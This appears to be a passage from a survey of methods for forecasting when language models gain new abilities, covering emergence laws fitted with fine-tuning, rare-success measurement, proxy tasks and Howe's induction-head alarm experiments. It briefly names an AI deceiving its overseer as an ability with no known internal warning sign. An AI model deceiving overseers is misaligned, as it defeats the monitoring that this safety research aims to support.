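D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and the researchers fit k, α and C to the results. They then set D to the number of examples in the few-shot prompt, which gives a forecast for models without fine-tuning.

The table illustrates this with invented numbers and natural logarithms. One curve has α = 1, k = 0.05 and C = 1.75. The other has α = 2, k = 0.0033 and C = 1.934.

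| Number of examples | Hinge if α = 1 | Hinge if α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 (fine-tuning) | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 2,000 (fine-tuning) | 2.13 | 2.12 |
| 500 (fine-tuning) | 2.06 | 2.06 |
| 5 (few-shot prompt, extrapolated) | 1.83 | 1.94 |

Suppose the best existing model has a loss of 2.0 and beats chance after fine-tuning on 500 examples but not with a few-shot prompt. According to the first curve, the ability will appear in ordinary models at a loss of 1.83, and according to the second, at 1.94. The curves differ by less than 0.01 where there are data, but their forecasts differ by 0.11.

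This is why experiments with little fine-tuning data are valuable. Snell and colleagues found that subsets of a few hundred examples were often important for accuracy, and gave them more weight. But if the subsets are too small, no existing model will get past the hinge, the point where performance starts to rise above chance.

The researchers could include the few-shot failures in the fit as evidence that the ability had not yet appeared. The fit also allowed for fine-tuning raising the flat part of the curve, because a model can learn superficial patterns from the examples. On GSM8K, for instance, always giving the most common answer in the training set scores 2.6% without any arithmetic.

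### How far ahead the forecasts reached

Snell and colleagues tested the law on four benchmarks where the larger OpenLLaMA models had already shown the ability. They fitted it using only the 3-billion-parameter model, which was at or near chance throughout, and compared the forecast with the hinge in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. All four forecasts were within 0.1 nats. (A nat is the unit of loss when it uses natural logarithms.)

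They then left out the stronger saved versions to see how early a forecast could succeed. For the earliest successful forecast, the table gives the compute behind the first model to show the ability, divided by the compute behind the best model used for the forecast. The last column converts this ratio to time, assuming that effective compute grows ninefold a year, the rate Anthropic uses to illustrate normal progress.

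| Benchmark | What it tests | Reach in compute | Time at ninefold growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 4.3 times | 8.0 months |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 3.9 times | 7.4 months |
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 2.3 times | 4.5 months |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 1.9 times | 3.5 months |

If safeguards take six months to build, the MMLU and GSM8K forecasts would have come just early enough, and the other two would have come too late. If progress had been twice as fast, all four would have come too late. For comparison, Snell and colleagues note that OpenAI has predicted performance across a thousandfold increase in compute, but only for abilities that its smaller models already showed.

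The actual warning could be longer, because the hinge marks only the point where a model starts to beat chance, and a dangerous level of skill may come later. The method does not predict how quickly scores rise after the hinge, so a developer could not rely on this extra time.

The tests were also easier than a real forecast. Snell and colleagues compared several formulas on the same four benchmarks and already knew where performance on each began to rise. On GSM8K, one forecast narrowly failed, although forecasts using less and more compute both succeeded. The researchers attribute this to noise, but a developer with a single forecast could not tell whether noise had made it wrong.

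### A forecast for a harder task

The researchers also tested the method on APPS, a set of difficult programming problems closer to the abilities of leading models. Meta's Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters solved 0.04% of the problems, and the 70-billion version solved 0.16%. Fine-tuning again moved the hinge towards weaker models. From this, the researchers forecast that the ability would appear about 0.15 nats beyond the largest model, or at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion.

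Nobody could check this forecast, because Meta had not trained a larger Llama 2 on the same data. By the paper's standard, it would count as successful if it were within 0.1 nats of the true hinge, which could then be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.25 nats beyond the 70-billion-parameter model. The predicted 0.15 nats corresponds to a model 4.6 times as large, so that range covers models of very different sizes.

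Changing the training data can also shift the point at which an ability emerges. OpenLLaMA's second version, which differs from the first only in its training text, acquired the MMLU ability earlier. The emergence law correctly predicted which version would acquire it first, but only after the researchers had fitted the law separately to each one. A developer that added much more code to its training data therefore could not rely on the old APPS forecast.

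### Later work on small models

Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, tested a simpler use of fine-tuning. They fine-tuned saved versions of a 1-billion-parameter model and used its scores to predict those of a 13-billion-parameter model. R-squared averaged only 0.29 over four benchmarks, about the same as the 0.30 average over six benchmarks without fine-tuning. This shows that fine-tuning a weak model is not enough to make its score informative, but it does not test the emergence law, because they did not vary the amount of fine-tuning data or extrapolate to a few-shot prompt.

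The rBridge method did much better, with an average R-squared of 0.87. It measures how well the small model predicts, token by token, the reasoning that a leading model wrote for each problem. Tokens count for more if the leading model was confident about them, so a calculation matters more than a line break. This gives a smooth signal even when the small model cannot solve any of the problems.

The method is useful to a company whose models are behind the leaders. In its present form, it can't predict an ability that no model has yet, because it needs a leading model that can already reason well about the task. The researchers also used known results from the larger model to fit the relationship. Human experts could write the solutions in place of the leading model, but if the task were to design a weapon, they would have to work out a solution that nobody wants written down.

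### Measuring very rare successes

Some earlier methods looked for signs of an ability that ordinary tests are too coarse to detect. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) introduced PassUntil, which has a model attempt a task repeatedly until it succeeds. PassUntil measured success rates of around one in 100,000 in small models that would score zero on almost any normal test.

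On many tasks, log(−log P) fell in a nearly straight line as log N rose, where P is this success rate and N is the model's number of parameters. Suppose a model with 0.3 billion parameters succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, so −log P is 11.5, and each fourfold increase in size halves −log P. A model with 1.2 billion parameters would then succeed 0.3% of the time, one with 4.8 billion 5.6% of the time, and one with 19.2 billion 24% of the time. The two smallest models would score zero or close to it on a test of 100 questions.

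For one code-generation task, the prediction was within 0.05% of the actual result. But Berti and colleagues note that the study only tested models up to 2.4 billion parameters. On some tasks, performance also accelerated faster than the formula allows, so a forecast would have predicted the ability later than it appeared. Measuring a success rate of one in 100,000 is feasible only if attempts are cheap and a program can grade them, which rules out most long or hazardous tasks.

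Breaking a task into steps is another way to find a signal. In *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025), models scored close to zero until they reached about 2 × 10²⁵ training operations, and then improved suddenly. A straight line fitted to the weaker models correctly predicted how the five best would do on every step except the last. In one group of problems the last step was a simple division, so the researchers suspect that errors had built up over the earlier steps. For a dangerous task, the last step is usually the one that matters, so accurate forecasts of the earlier steps could be falsely reassuring.

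Forecasts can also be too high. *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (2023) trained statistical models on past benchmark results and found that the models often overestimated scores, sometimes predicting an emergent ability that did not appear.

### Choosing substitute tasks

Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Predictable Emergent Abilities of LLMs*, used ordinary tasks to predict tool use, an ability that early versions of a model lack. They searched 42 candidate benchmarks for substitutes that ranked finished models in much the same order as the tool-use test did, and whose scores depended more on the training data than on luck.

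To check for luck, they trained five small models on different datasets and three on shuffled versions of the same data, then divided the variance of the first group's scores by that of the second. The ratio was 57 for a Chinese reading-comprehension test but only 0.9 for a test of logical inference, so the logical inference scores varied more from luck than from the data.

A follow-up, *Predicting Emergent Tool Use in LLMs Before It Emerges*, used the chosen tasks to rank six training set-ups by their eventual skill with tools, at two model sizes. At the end of pretraining, the ranking misordered zero to two of the 15 pairs of set-ups, compared with six to ten for a ranking based on prediction error. The method was less accurate earlier in training. After 0.5 trillion of the 3.6 trillion training tokens, it misordered five pairs for the smaller model and three for the larger one, when guessing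 would misorder about seven or eight.

Like much related work, these rankings help developers choose between datasets. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a comparison of 25 datasets in which experiments with 0.01% of the full compute made results on five benchmarks over 80% predictable. But a ranking doesn't predict when a model will gain an ability, which developers need to estimate to plan safeguards.

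### The mechanism behind copying a pattern

The alternative is to look inside the network. This works only if researchers know which mechanism produces the ability. One of the best-understood mechanisms is the one that continues a repeated sequence such as "A B C A B".

Two kinds of attention head do this together. A *previous-token head* records at each position which token came just before it. An *induction head* then finds an earlier position whose record matches the current token, and copies the token there. In the example, the current token is B. The record at C's position shows that B came before it, so the induction head attends to that position and predicts C. The network needs at least two layers for this, because the induction head uses what the previous-token head has already recorded.

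The order in which the heads form makes an early warning possible. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) reports that previous-token heads develop first and induction heads follow in later layers. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment that supports a causal link between the two. When researchers built the previous-token head's contribution directly into the attention calculation, one-layer networks learned to use repeated context, which they otherwise never do, and deeper networks learned to do so earlier.

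The previous-token head is therefore a real component of the ability, at least in standard networks. Researchers have found similar sequences for other abilities, such as attention patterns that follow grammatical structure forming before a model does better on a grammar test. But Barez and colleagues warn that nearly all this evidence is retrospective, because researchers studied the finished mechanism and then searched earlier saved versions of the model for signs of it.

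### Forecasting individual training runs

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) made forecasts and checked them against new training runs. In the main experiment, 30 small two-layer networks learned the same artificial language and differed only in their random seeds. Some sequences in the language repeated, so a network could improve its predictions by learning to copy.

Howe set an alarm to go off when the strongest previous-token head in the first layer reached a score of 0.10, and counted the ability as present when repetition improved the network's predictions by at least 2 nats in two consecutive tests. The ability appeared between training steps 5,650 and 7,400, depending on the seed.

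Networks whose alarm came earlier almost always acquired the ability earlier. The rank correlation between the two times was 0.977, where 1 means exactly the same order. The alarm came a median of 975 steps before the ability, about 15% of the time the ability took to appear.

Howe compared this with an alarm based on training loss, using the threshold that worked best in hindsight. The loss alarm's rank correlation was also 0.977, but its median lead was only 50 steps, and in at least one run it went off after the ability appeared. It was detecting the change as it happened, which a developer who compared only the correlations would have missed.

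Howe found almost no correlation between early improvements in copying and the timing (rank correlation −0.03). In this case the internal signal gave a warning that neither the loss nor the behavior did.

Howe then tested the rule, without further changes, on new networks. The rule predicted that the ability would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. The prediction was right for all 10 networks in a test with a wider design and less repetition, and for 9 of 10 in a test with a different artificial language. The rule gave no false alarms in the six runs where the ability could not form.

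### Runs in which the ability cannot appear

Researchers can measure false alarms only if some training runs never acquire the ability, so Howe designed 15 runs as negative cases. In ten of them, the training text contained no repetition, so training did not teach the networks to copy. The other five used one-layer networks, which cannot form induction heads. The alarm did not go off in any of the 15 runs.

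That result was less reassuring than it seemed. In the simple language, the next token depended only on the current one, so a previous-token head was useful only for copying. Without repetition the head did not form, so the experiment could not test whether it would raise a false alarm.

Howe next tried to trigger false alarms with a language in which the next token also depended on the previous one. This made a previous-token head useful for ordinary prediction, whether or not anything repeated. The head formed in all ten runs where copying was impossible, giving a false alarm in each.

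| Alarm | False alarms, simple language | False alarms, trap language |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head alone | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Previous-token head and early copying behavior together | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The combined alarm went off only when the same test showed that the head had formed and that the network's copying had begun to improve. In the trap language, it ranked all ten networks that acquired the ability in the correct order, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. Early improvement in copying was not reliable alone either, since it gave temporary false alarms in two of those ten runs.

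This is the most useful result for designing precursor tests because it shows that a component can be necessary for an ability and still predict it poorly. Models learn planning and tool use because these skills help with ordinary work, just as the networks trained on the trap language learned previous-token heads. An evaluator who tests a precursor only on models that have no other use for it will underestimate its false alarm rate.

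The combined alarm goes off only after a network shows some trace of the behavior, so it can't give warning before then. It raised no false alarms in ten runs, but with so few runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level.

### When the training method changes

The fixed lead of about 975 steps turned out to depend on the training settings. Halving the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights, made the gap between the alarm and the ability 2.27 times as long. Halving the number of examples per step made it 2.35 times as long. The earlier blind tests had succeeded because their changes happened not to affect the pace of learning.

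A proportional rule worked better. Across 80 runs, the alarm typically came after 84% of the time the ability took to appear, with a range from 74% to 90%. Howe therefore predicted that the ability would appear between 1.11 and 1.36 times the alarm time. For example, an alarm at step 5,000 gives a forecast of steps 5,550 to 6,800. The rule was correct in all five runs of another blind test, which used a learning rate Howe had not tried before. Nobody knows why the proportion is so stable, or whether it holds for other abilities.

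Another set of experiments gave stronger evidence that forecasts can fail when training changes. Howe studied 466 runs in which small networks showed grokking, or sudden late improvement on new problems. One forecasting method combined several signals and gave 10,400 steps of warning with few false alarms. But when Howe altered the training method, the forecast's median warning fell to zero. The new training method disrupted the same signals that had suppressed false alarms.

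Another probe seemed to signal the ability 34,200 steps in advance. In a follow-up test it raised false alarms, and within individual runs it had mostly detected Howe's changes to the training rather than the approaching ability. Without negative cases and a second test, it would have looked like the best indicator.

### What fine-tuning would need at the frontier

To use an emergence law to predict a dangerous ability, a developer needs a training set for that ability. Snell and colleagues used hundreds or thousands of solved problems per benchmark. For MMLU, which has no training set, they fine-tuned on the test questions and scored the models on a separate set. No comparable collection exists of successful attacks on power grids or recipes for new pathogens, and assembling one would itself be dangerous. The fine-tuned models would also need strong security.

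Developers could use safer tasks that resemble the dangerous one, but they would then have to show that both abilities emerge at the same point. Snell and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills. A few hundred examples might teach a model one step of a network intrusion without teaching it to plan the whole operation.

Changes in training method are a problem for this law too. It was derived from models with similar designs and training, and Snell and colleagues do not know whether it would hold for a very different architecture or for a model trained to imitate another model. Because the law measures progress by pretraining loss, it also does not cover later reinforcement learning, which can add abilities without changing that loss.

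If a model's weights are stolen or openly released, its developer may not need to extrapolate to few-shot performance. An attacker can fine-tune the model, so the danger begins when fine-tuned models start to beat chance. That happens earlier than it does with few-shot prompting, and the developer can observe it directly. If a model beats chance after fine-tuning on 500 examples, the few-shot forecast overstates the time left before someone with the weights and 500 examples could do the same.

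### What internal monitoring would need

Internal monitoring depends on knowing the mechanism in advance. Researchers had studied induction heads for years before Howe's experiment, but nobody has a comparable account of how a network plans a cyberattack or deceives an overseer. Howe acknowledges that most worrying abilities have no known internal precursor.

Developers also train each leading model only once, whereas Howe could calibrate the forecast on a group of nearly identical networks, all small enough to train on a single consumer graphics card. Public models show the same order of events. In seven sets of models from three families, the previous-token head formed before the copying ability, and an early version of OLMo 2 had the head but not the ability. But each set provided only one run for its settings, so it could not show whether a forecast would be right for a particular run.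 In one small Pythia model, the induction heads also weakened late in training, so an ability may partly fade after it appears.

Howe suggests that developers build a library of negative cases at larger scale by removing the training data that an ability needs. The Deep Ignorance project has already done something similar for another purpose. According to Barez and colleagues, it filtered text related to biological hazards from the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models, which did not acquire the targeted knowledge. Evaluators could test a proposed biological precursor on such models. If it predicted the dangerous ability in them too, it would probably be measuring general scientific skill.

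Monitoring attention heads could become obsolete if developers adopt an architecture that doesn't have them. Baherwani and colleagues found that, on one artificial task, a network without ordinary attention learned the required pattern about ten times as efficiently as a standard network.

Even a working alarm might not give much time. If Howe's proportions held for a large training run and the alarm came on day 50, the ability would appear between about day 56 and day 68. That would leave one to two and a half weeks, enough to pause the run, restrict access to the weights and start thorough tests, but not to build safeguards that take six months.
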